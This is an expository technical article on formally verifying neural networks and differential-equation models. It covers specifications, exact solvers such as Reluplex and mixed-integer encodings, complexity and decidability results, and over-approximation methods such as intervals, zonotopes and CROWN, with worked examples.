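# Guarantees for neural networks and differential-equation models: what can be proved and where proofs fail

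## Networks, differential equations and what counts as a guarantee

Formal verification of neural networks is a branch of computer science that aims to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in some set. It grew out of proving computer programs correct, and it overlaps with control theory, where engineers have long used differential equations to prove that a machine settles down or stays out of danger. Proofs are possible in both fields because a network, once trained, is a fixed function built from additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear operations, and, similarly, a differential equation and a starting state usually determine everything that follows. How much a proof can establish depends on the exact question, and people use the word "guarantee" for several different things.

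### Networks and differential equations

A feedforward network is a stack of layers in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. A layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $A$, adds a list of biases $b$ and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, so it computes $\sigma(Ax+b)$. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network does well on examples, and verification begins afterwards, when they are fixed. The nonlinear function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions, and on each region the network is a linear function plus a constant.

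Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

$$N(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2).$$

This network computes the larger of its two inputs, so "the max network" is a fair name for it.

A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same map at every step to its previous hidden state and the new input, $h_t=R(h_{t-1},x_t)$. Feeding the max network its own previous output as $x_1$ makes it a recurrent network whose state is the largest number so far. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on a whole sequence of vectors. Its attention layers give each position a weighted average of vectors from the sequence, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A feedforward network then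 acts on each position separately, and the model stacks many such pairs of layers.

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate of change of a state as a function of that state, $z'(t)=F(z(t))$. An initial condition, $z(0)=z_0$, determines a single solution if $F$ is Lipschitz, meaning that its value never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its argument. Every ReLU network is Lipschitz. The flow of the equation is the map that takes each starting state $z_0$ to the state at time $t$.

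In a neural ODE the right-hand side $F$ is itself a neural network. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues proposed these models in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2018). A numerical solver computes the output, which is the solution at some fixed time. They started from residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, $h_{t+1}=h_t+f(h_t)$. This has the form of an Euler step, $z+hF(z)$, the simplest approximation to the flow over a short time $h$. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their neural ODE misclassified 0.42% of the test images, against 0.41% for a residual network with nearly three times as many parameters.

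The max network also gives a neural ODE. With inputs $z$ and $-z$, it returns $|z|$, which yields the equation $z'=|z|$. From a positive starting value $z_0$, the solution is $e^{t}z_0$, which grows without limit. From a negative one, it is $e^{-t}z_0$, which increases towards zero but never reaches it. This proves that a state starting below zero stays below zero forever.

### Specifications and reachable sets

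Verification deals with narrow properties of a network that people can state exactly. It can't prove that an image classifier recognises dogs as dogs because, as Bollig points out, a mathematical definition of a picture of a dog is extremely hard to write down, and anyone who had one would probably not need the network. It can deal with requirements such as that a small change to an image should not change its label (local robustness), that a decision about a loan should not depend on the applicant's gender, or that a small network should always choose the same class as the large one it replaces. A specification is a precise statement of this kind, about which outputs or states are allowed for which inputs or starting states.

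*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes specifications in a common form: if the input $x$ lies in a set $\mathcal{X}$, then the output $f(x)$ lies in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. Fairness and equivalence compare two runs, so they fit this form only after one places two networks side by side and treats them as one. An input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output falls outside $\mathcal{Y}$ is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the specification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example. If $f(x)=x$, inputs can be anywhere within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1, then $x=0.99$ is a counterexample.

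For the max network, the specification is that $N(x_1,x_2)$ equals the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for every pair of real numbers. The proof goes by cases:

- If $x_2\ge 0$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)=x_2-0=x_2$. If $x_2<0$, the same expression is $0-(-x_2)=x_2$. Either way $N(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+x_2$.
- If $x_1\ge x_2$, this equals $(x_1-x_2)+x_2=x_1$, the larger input.
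- If $x_1<x_2$, it equals $0+x_2=x_2$, again the larger input.

No pair of numbers escapes these cases, so a few lines of algebra cover infinitely many inputs.

The reachable set is the set of all outputs that a system can produce from a given set of inputs, or all states that it can reach from a given set of starting states. If both inputs of the max network range over the interval from 0 to 1, the reachable set is exactly $[0,1]$, and a specification such as "the output is at most 1" holds because the reachable set lies inside the allowed set. Finding the exact set for a large network takes a lot of computation, so many methods compute an over-approximation instead, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and usually more. For example, bounding the three neurons of the max network separately shows that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ each lie between 0 and 1 and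 that $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ is 0, so the output lies in $[0,2]$. This proves that the output never exceeds 2 but does not settle whether it ever exceeds 1, because the calculation ignores the fact that $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2$ cannot both be 1.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system meets its specification, or to find a counterexample. It is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. Liu and colleagues define these properties for a verifier that returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Under their definitions, soundness requires every "holds" to be correct, while completeness requires every "violated" to be correct and rules out "unknown". They list termination, the requirement that the program always finishes, as a separate property.

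Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "holds" is complete by the definition Liu and colleagues use. Authors also define the terms differently. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts a false counterexample against a verifier's soundness, whereas Liu and colleagues count it against completeness. The definition matters when a tool is described as sound, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time, while a false proof can lead engineers to deploy an unsafe system.

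### Proofs, tests, statistical bounds and approximation theorems

Bollig's notes contain a second network with the same shape as the max network but with untidy weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, like those training might produce. It returns 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). On (−5, −3), however, all three of its neurons output zero, so only the final bias remains and the network returns 0.07 instead of −3. A tester who had seen only the first three results would reasonably conclude that the network approximates the maximum.

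A test shows what happens only on the inputs tried. More tests help, but Liu and colleagues describe the space of inputs as effectively infinite, and untried inputs need not resemble the tried ones.

Testing a network on random inputs from a fixed distribution gives a statistical bound on how often it fails on inputs from that distribution. If the network fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent draws all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. After 1,000 passes and no failures, one can therefore state with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.46%. The method works on a network of any size, but the bound applies only to the distribution sampled. For example, a calculation by cases shows that the untidy network is never wrong by more than 0.86 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10. Someone who samples only from that square and accepts errors up to 1 will never see a failure,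 even though the network's answer at (−5, −3) is wrong by more than 3.

Proofs can also involve probability, which makes the terms easy to confuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume a probability distribution over inputs and compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. Their method uses samples to decide how to divide the input space, but the range itself has no confidence level. *BaB-prob* (2025) describes a method whose answers do have one. It runs until its confidence reaches $1-10^{-4}$ or time runs out. The experiments also counted answers below that level as successes, but more than 99.5% of the successful answers reached it. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting under the US National Science Foundation, similarly distinguishes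 worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and confidence intervals. It also warns that probabilistic guarantees are hard to integrate into an argument about a larger system, particularly one that mixes AI with ordinary software.

Approximation theorems are further still from a guarantee about a particular network. The best known, the universal approximation theorem, states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, some network with enough neurons stays within that tolerance everywhere on the region. The theorem establishes that such a network exists, but gives no information about the one that training produced. For example, a network with three hidden neurons can compute the maximum of two numbers exactly, but the untidy network, which also has three hidden neurons, does not.

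### One pass, many steps, all time

For a feedforward network, a specification concerns a single pass from input to output. Recurrent networks, controllers and differential equations involve behavior over time, so it also matters how much time the specification covers.

The running-maximum network from above starts with a state of 0 and receives inputs between 0 and 1. The claim that the new state is at least as large as the old one concerns a single pass, while the claim that the state never exceeds 1 concerns all time. Induction proves the second claim, because the state starts below 1, and if the old state and the new input are both at most 1, so is the larger of them. If a slight fault makes the network multiply its state by 1.01 at every step, the state stays below 2 for 69 steps on every possible sequence of inputs, but exceeds 2 at step 70 if the first input was 1. A proof for a bounded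 number of steps can therefore be correct without showing whether the property holds later.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, study such properties for networks that act repeatedly on an uncertain environment. They write specifications in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "at the next step", "always", "at some point" and "until". A bounded specification needs only the next-step operator, repeated as necessary, so one can join a copy of the network for each step into a single feedforward network, which grows with the number of steps. No finite number of copies is enough for an unbounded specification. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for systems that linear inequalities can describe, an algorithm can settle every bounded specification, but no algorithm can settle every unbounded one.

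A safety guarantee for a differential-equation model must cover every instant, and even one second contains infinitely many. Computing the state at separate times therefore does not prove that it stayed safe in between.

### How hard a question can be

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one algorithm answers every case correctly in finite time, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, Gödel, Turing and Church disproved in the 1930s David Hilbert's belief that all mathematical problems were solvable. Many cases in an undecidable class may still be solvable. For example, the one-sentence induction for the running maximum answered a question about all time.

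Decidable problems differ enormously in the time and memory they require, and complexity theory classifies them by how these requirements grow with the size of the input. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is "Does this network violate its specification?", the certificate is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, which would mean that P is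 strictly smaller than NP, but this remains a conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that it is often regarded as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science.

PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that the certificates may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. NEXPTIME is known to contain problems outside NP, but whether PSPACE does too is an open question. These classes describe how the time or memory needed for the hardest cases grows with the size of the input, so a problem can be NP-complete even if many of the cases that engineers meet are easy.

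### Four kinds of approximation error

Even where a question is decidable and the algebra is right, an approximation can come between the proof and the system that people run.

Relaxation error is the slack introduced when a verifier replaces a network with simpler bounds, such as $[0,2]$ in place of $[0,1]$. It can prevent a sound verifier from proving something true, but cannot make it prove something false. Discretisation error is the difference between a differential equation and the finite steps a computer takes to solve it. For $z'=|z|$, an Euler step of length 1.5 carries the state from −1 to 0.5, crossing zero, which no true solution does. Modelling error is the difference between a learned or assumed model and the real system, so a property proved for a model of an aircraft may not hold for the aircraft. Rounding error is the difference between exact real arithmetic and the finite-precision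 arithmetic of hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a network that flips its classes in one deployment environment, although the theoretical network does not.

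## Exact verification of feedforward networks and its cost

The proof that the max network computes a maximum was by cases, and the same method settles any question about a ReLU network that can be stated in linear arithmetic. But the number of cases can double with every neuron.

### One linear program for each on/off pattern

For a given input, a ReLU neuron is on if the number it receives is at least zero and off if that number is negative. If we fix which neurons are on, the network becomes a linear function of the input plus a constant. The number each neuron receives also has this form, so the input must satisfy one linear inequality per neuron. That number must be at least zero if the neuron is on and negative if it is off.

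Searching for a counterexample with a given on/off pattern is therefore a linear program, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, or that maximize a linear quantity subject to them. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time. A network with $k$ neurons has at most $2^k$ patterns, so a verifier can solve one linear program for each. The specification holds exactly when none of them yields a counterexample.

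Bounding each neuron of the max network separately did not determine whether the output can exceed 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Since $x_2$ is never negative here, the second neuron is always on and the third contributes nothing, which leaves two patterns to check. The output is $(x_1-x_2)+x_2=x_1$ when the first neuron is on and $x_2$ when it is off, so it cannot exceed 1.

Specifications can also combine inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", which only adds cases. Bollig also allows "for every" and "there exists", and decides the resulting formulas with automata that read real numbers as infinite strings of symbols. Both approaches assume that the weights are rational numbers, so a computer can work with them exactly.

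In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with much larger networks. They used 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose designers wanted to replace a lookup table of over 2 GB with networks that fit in 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". It has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, which gives $2^{300}\approx 2\times10^{90}$ activation patterns. A computer solving a billion linear programs per second would need about $6\times10^{73}$ years to check them all.

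Most of these patterns cannot occur. Each of the 50 neurons in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space, and 50 such boundaries cut the space into at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{50}{i}=2{,}369{,}936$$

regions, although 50 neurons have about $10^{15}$ patterns. Within each region, the neurons of the next layer again switch along flat boundaries, so six layers produce at most $2{,}369{,}936^6\approx 2\times10^{38}$ regions. That is a huge reduction, and still far too many to list.

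### How solvers avoid listing the patterns

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, delays considering a neuron's two cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts from values violating some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the neuron's activation function.

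Katz and colleagues illustrate Reluplex on a small network that adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and so outputs $|x|$. Reluplex searches for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0. Because the output must be at least 0.5, Reluplex raises it to 0.5, then raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 to match. That neuron now outputs 0.5 while its input is still 0, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5, which also sets $x$ to 0.5. The second neuron then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0, so $x = 0.5$ is a solution, found without splitting into cases.

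When repairs to the same neuron keep failing (the experiments set the limit at five), Reluplex splits on that neuron, trying it first in one state and then the other. After a split, it tightens the bounds on the other variables. If a neuron can no longer receive a negative number, it stays on for the rest of that branch. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons determined the states of all the others. If the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the contradiction and undoes every later one.

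The property that took the most computation in tests by Katz and colleagues was that, if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. (The lowest score marks the best advisory.) Reluplex proved this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1,522,384 splits, or roughly 37,000 splits per network. Of nine other properties, Reluplex could not settle one and found two to be false. One of these failed on 35 networks, in a way that Katz and colleagues describe as acceptable behavior. The other failed on the single network tested, with a counterexample on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Proof time depended heavily on the size of the input region. For one input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same within a distance of 0.01, and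 about four hours for a distance of 0.1. The method is exact, but the program ran in floating-point arithmetic, which, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge, does not guarantee soundness.

Another approach hands the problem to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that a neuron receives $s$ and outputs $y$, and that $s$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding that, with a single constant $M$, looks like this:

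$$y-r=s,\qquad 0\le y\le M(1-z),\qquad 0\le r\le Mz,\qquad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $z=0$, then $r=0$ and $y=s$, so the neuron is on. If $z=1$, then $y=0$ and the neuron is off. The encoding needs a bound on every neuron, which in general exists only if the specification bounds every input.

A mixed-integer solver begins by letting each $z$ take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a single linear program that covers all the patterns, plus some combinations that no real input produces. If this program has no solution, there is no counterexample. Otherwise the solver fixes one $z$ at 0 and then at 1, and repeats this with the other $z$s, discarding a branch of patterns whenever its linear program has no solution.

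Mixed-integer programming did not work well on ACAS Xu in 2017. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, eight simple problems and four hours for each. It solved three in about a second and none of the others. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. Some newer tools still use mixed-integer programming. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses it for smaller networks after computing tight bounds on the neurons, though its main method is branch and bound with relaxations that take less computation.

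### Turning a logical formula into a network

No known method is fast on every ReLU network, and if P is different from NP, none exists. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a formula such as

$$(a\ \text{or not}\ b\ \text{or}\ c)\ \text{and}\ (\text{not}\ a\ \text{or}\ b\ \text{or}\ c),$$

in which every clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. If one can quickly translate any such formula into a question about a network, then a fast verifier would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

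Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause ($a$ or not $b$ or $c$) becomes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1-a-(1-b)-c\bigr).$$

The sum $a+(1-b)+c$ counts how many of the three parts are true. If none is true, the neuron outputs 1 and the expression equals 0. If at least one is true, the neuron outputs 0 and the expression equals 1.

The inputs of a network are real numbers, though, and fractions would spoil the translation. If every variable is ½, every clause has a count of 1.5, so each clause expression equals 1 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. A second expression rules this out:

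$$t(x)=x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1).$$

It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to ½ at $x=½$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$, so on $[0,1]$ it is zero only at the endpoints.

For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, write $C_j$ for the expression of clause $j$ and take the network

$$N(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}C_j(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}t(x_i),\qquad x\in[0,1]^n.$$

No $C_j$ exceeds 1 and no $t(x_i)$ is negative, so the output is never more than $m$. It equals $m$ only if every $t(x_i)$ is 0 and every $C_j$ is 1, which means that every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula gives an output of $m$. The specification "the output is always below $m$" is therefore false exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A computer can build the network from the formula in polynomial time, so verification is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

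Katz and colleagues had proposed a similar reduction, but their test for excluding fractions was faulty. For a very small $\varepsilon$, they required $\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1+\varepsilon)$ to be at most $\varepsilon$, and claimed that this forces $x$ to lie within $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1. Both terms are zero at the problematic value $x=½$, so it passes. Sälzer and Lange showed that the test accepts every number in $[0,1]$ and replaced it with an exact test, $-t(x)$. Katz and colleagues also corrected the error in an extended version of their paper.

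NP-completeness also requires that the problem be in NP. The natural certificate is a counterexample, but counterexamples consist of real numbers, and it isn't obvious that any of them has a short description. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out this gap in the original proof. Their proof instead uses the on/off pattern as the certificate, with one bit per neuron, and checks it by solving one linear program. If a counterexample exists, so does a short one, because a linear program with rational coefficients and an optimal solution has an optimal solution that can be written in polynomially many digits.

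Deciding whether a violation exists is in NP. Deciding whether a specification holds on every input is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. Most researchers expect NP and coNP to differ, and if they do, some true specifications of ReLU networks have no short proof of any kind.

### How simple a hard network can be

Verification is hard even for simple architectures. Since $x_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ on $[0,1]$, the network $N$ needs just one hidden layer of $m+2n$ neurons and a single output. Sälzer and Lange proved NP-hardness for this case with a network of the same size. They also proved it for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, any one negative rational number and any one positive rational number. Limiting the number of ReLU neurons does make the problem easy. With at most ten, for example, 1,024 linear programs always suffice.

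The network $N$ has one hidden layer, whose width grows with the formula. The preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification is NP-complete in the opposite case, where networks can be deep but have four inputs and at most four neurons in each layer. The construction can represent the variables of a long formula with so few inputs because it stores a whole string of bits in the digits of one number.

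The encoding represents a string of bits as a base-4 fraction, using the digit 1 for a 0 bit and the digit 3 for a 1 bit. The string 10 becomes $3/4+1/16=0.8125$. Multiplying by 4 gives 3.25, which reveals the first digit, 3, and leaves 0.25, the code for the remaining bit. Codes that begin with 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that begin with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. A ReLU network can compute only continuous functions, and the gap between these ranges lets such a function distinguish them. (Ordinary binary has no such gap, since 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number.) By repeating this operation across its layers, the network can carry out every step of a program that checks a certificate.

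Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, and they cause the same problem as fractions did in the SAT reduction. The fourth coordinate detects them. It starts at zero, becomes positive if the network reads a digit other than 1 or 3, and never decreases. The specification counts an output as a violation only if this coordinate is still zero. According to Bournez and colleagues, verification takes polynomial time at width 1, and the width-2 case is open. They apply the same construction to networks that run for many steps, where the results are much worse.

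### Smooth activation functions

A network with a smooth nonlinear function, such as tanh or the sigmoid $\sigma(x)=e^x/(e^x+1)$, has no on/off patterns, so the argument for decidability does not apply. We can still translate verification into the question of whether a system of equations and inequalities with addition, multiplication and exponentials has a real solution. For example, $y=\tanh(t)$ holds exactly when $y(e^{t}+e^{-t})=e^{t}-e^{-t}$.

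The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement of real arithmetic without exponentials. He asked whether the same is true when exponentials are included, and the question has been open since the 1950s. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie found an algorithm that decides every statement with exponentials if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) explains that the conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the algorithm always stops, and that any answer it gives is correct regardless. So an exact verifier for tanh networks exists in principle, but nobody has proved that it always finishes.

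Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved a result in the other direction. Suppose that some verifier could settle every exact question about networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer function, $\mathrm{NLReLU}(x)=\ln(1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x))$. Then the answer to Tarski's question would be yes. The main step is an identity for $0<x<1$,

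$$\sigma^{-1}(x)-2\tanh^{-1}(x)+\mathrm{NLReLU}(x)=\ln x,$$

which makes it possible to express logarithms in a verification question. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and from there Isac and colleagues recover enough of exponential arithmetic to encode Tarski's problem.

The proof of this equivalence needs NLReLU, which Isac and colleagues concede is not a mainstream choice, and they list removing it as future work. Exact verification could therefore be decidable for networks that use only tanh or only the sigmoid, even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Earlier work that they cite had already shown it to be decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

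The answer to an exact question can depend on whether an output precisely touches a threshold, which no calculation to finitely many digits can establish. Bournez and colleagues therefore also study a version with a tolerance $\delta$. The verifier must answer "violated" if some input brings the output within $\delta$ of the forbidden set, and "holds" if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. In all other cases, either answer counts as correct. A "holds" therefore proves that every output is at least $\delta$ away from the forbidden set, while a "violated" may be a false alarm caused by an output that came close to the set without entering it.

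This version is decidable, and Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, the sigmoid and most other common activation functions. To check a proposed counterexample, one computes its output to within $\delta/4$ and tests whether the result is within $3\delta/2$ of the forbidden set. The computed distance is at most $5\delta/4$ when the answer must be "violated" and more than $7\delta/4$ when it must be "holds", so the test distinguishes the two cases. To prove hardness, they start from the width-4 ReLU network and use two extra neurons per layer to imitate ReLU with the smooth activation function. The tolerance removes the doubt about decidability, but the worst case is still no easier than for ReLU networks.

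### What NP-completeness implies for trained networks

NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases, so it does not rule out exact verification for networks of useful size. The networks in the proofs are built to encode formulas or programs, and the theorems do not show that training produces anything similar. Bournez and colleagues say they do not take their own result to explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Katz and colleagues compare the situation to that of SAT solvers, which often perform reasonably well in practice although SAT is NP-complete. Their method used 37,000 splits per ACAS Xu network, compared with a naive count of $10^{90}$ patterns, which is good evidence that the worst case was a poor guide to those networks.

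The number of unstable neurons is more informative than the size of the network. A neuron is unstable if it is on for some inputs in the region and off for others. If a verifier can show that all but 20 neurons are stable, it needs to solve at most about a million linear programs, whether the network has 300 neurons or 300,000. A smaller region usually leaves fewer unstable neurons, which probably explains much of the difference between 6 seconds and four hours in the robustness test. Bournez and colleagues say this number governs the performance of complete solvers in practice, and they list its exact effect on complexity as an open problem.

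The success on ACAS Xu doesn't show that larger networks will be easy to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, while an image classifier can have thousands, and Reluplex still ran out of time on some of them. When Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness over the entire input space, which requires encoding two copies of the network, they succeeded only on small networks. Which networks exact methods can verify has to be found by experiment, and depends largely on how quickly a verifier can compute bounds tight enough to show that most neurons are stable.

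## Proving bounds by over-approximation

A verifier can often prove a specification by computing an over-approximation of the reachable set, such as a box, and checking that the specification allows every point in it. This doesn't require examining any on/off patterns. Computer scientists call this approach abstract interpretation and have applied it to ordinary programs since the 1970s.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to compare the main methods:

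$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

If $x$ is negative, $f(x)=x+1$. Otherwise $f(x)=(x+1)-x=1$. The output therefore rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so the exact range is $[0,1]$.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one operation at a time. Adding $[a,b]$ to $[c,d]$ gives $[a+c,\,b+d]$, negating $[a,b]$ gives $[-b,-a]$, and applying ReLU to $[a,b]$ gives $[\mathrm{ReLU}(a),\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b)]$. In the example, $x+1$ lies in $[0,2]$, and so does $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ lies in $[0,1]$, the bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $[0-1,\,2-0]=[-1,2]$, which is three times as wide as the true range.

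This method takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, then the numbers its neurons receive have midpoints $Wc+b$ and half-widths $|W|r$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

Intervals are weak because they don't record how two quantities depend on the same input. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives the simplest example. For $x$ in $[0,1]$, $x-x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives $[-1,1]$. Similarly, $f$ could equal −1 only if $x$ were −1 in one neuron and 1 in the other.

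### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set that preserves these dependencies. The verifier writes every neuron's value as a linear expression in shared variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. Adding and scaling such expressions is exact, and $x-x$ cancels to 0. Only unstable neurons require an approximation.

In the example, $x+1$ is never negative, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ is exactly $x+1$. The other neuron is unstable, but its graph lies between the parallel lines $x/2$ and $x/2+1/2$. We can therefore write

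$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac14+\tfrac{e}{4},\qquad -1\le e\le 1,$$

where the new variable $e$ stands for the unknown position between the two lines. Subtracting this from $x+1$ gives $f(x)=\tfrac{x}{2}+\tfrac34-\tfrac{e}{4}$, which lies in $[0,\,1.5]$. The lower bound is now exact, but the upper bound is still too high.

### Linear bounds and CROWN

The two lines do not have to be parallel. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, a method that chooses them separately. If an unstable neuron receives a number $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then

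$$\lambda z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces a neuron by its upper line if the neuron has a positive coefficient in the current expression, and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes $z$ in terms of the previous layer, collects terms and repeats until only the inputs remain. Collecting terms is what allows dependencies to cancel. In the example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ has coefficient −1 and its upper line is $(x+1)/2$, so

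$$f(x)\le x+1-\lambda x=1+(1-\lambda)x\le 2-\lambda,$$

$$f(x)\ge x+1-\tfrac{x+1}{2}=\tfrac{x+1}{2}\ge 0.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives $[0,2]$. Setting $\lambda=\tfrac12$ makes the lines parallel and gives $[0,\,1.5]$, the same range as the zonotope. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the exact range, $[0,1]$.

In the last step, if each of the network's many inputs can change by up to $\varepsilon$, a linear function of them can rise or fall by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The method also needs $l$ and $u$ for every unstable neuron. It finds them by treating that neuron as an output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that CROWN could bound a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles tanh and the sigmoid, using tangents and chords of the curve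 as bounding lines.

CROWN chooses each slope from $l$ and $u$ alone, but the best slope also depends on the quantity being bounded. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1,1]$, the area between the two lines is 1 whatever the slope, yet the upper bound on $f$ varies from 2 to 1. For a lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ itself, slope 0 gives the exact answer, 0, and slope 1 gives −1. For a lower bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-x/2$, which equals $|x|/2$, slopes 0 and 1 both give −0.5, and only slope ½ gives the true minimum of 0.

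The program α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as variables. According to Ladner and colleagues, it adjusts them by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons and the output together. In the example, the upper bound $2-\lambda$ falls as $\lambda$ rises, so the search moves towards $\lambda=1$. The search can stop at any point, because any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound.

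### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose even with the best slopes, the verifier can split the problem on an unstable neuron. It separates the inputs that turn the neuron on from those that turn it off and computes new bounds for each part. It discards any part where the new bounds prove the specification and splits the others again.

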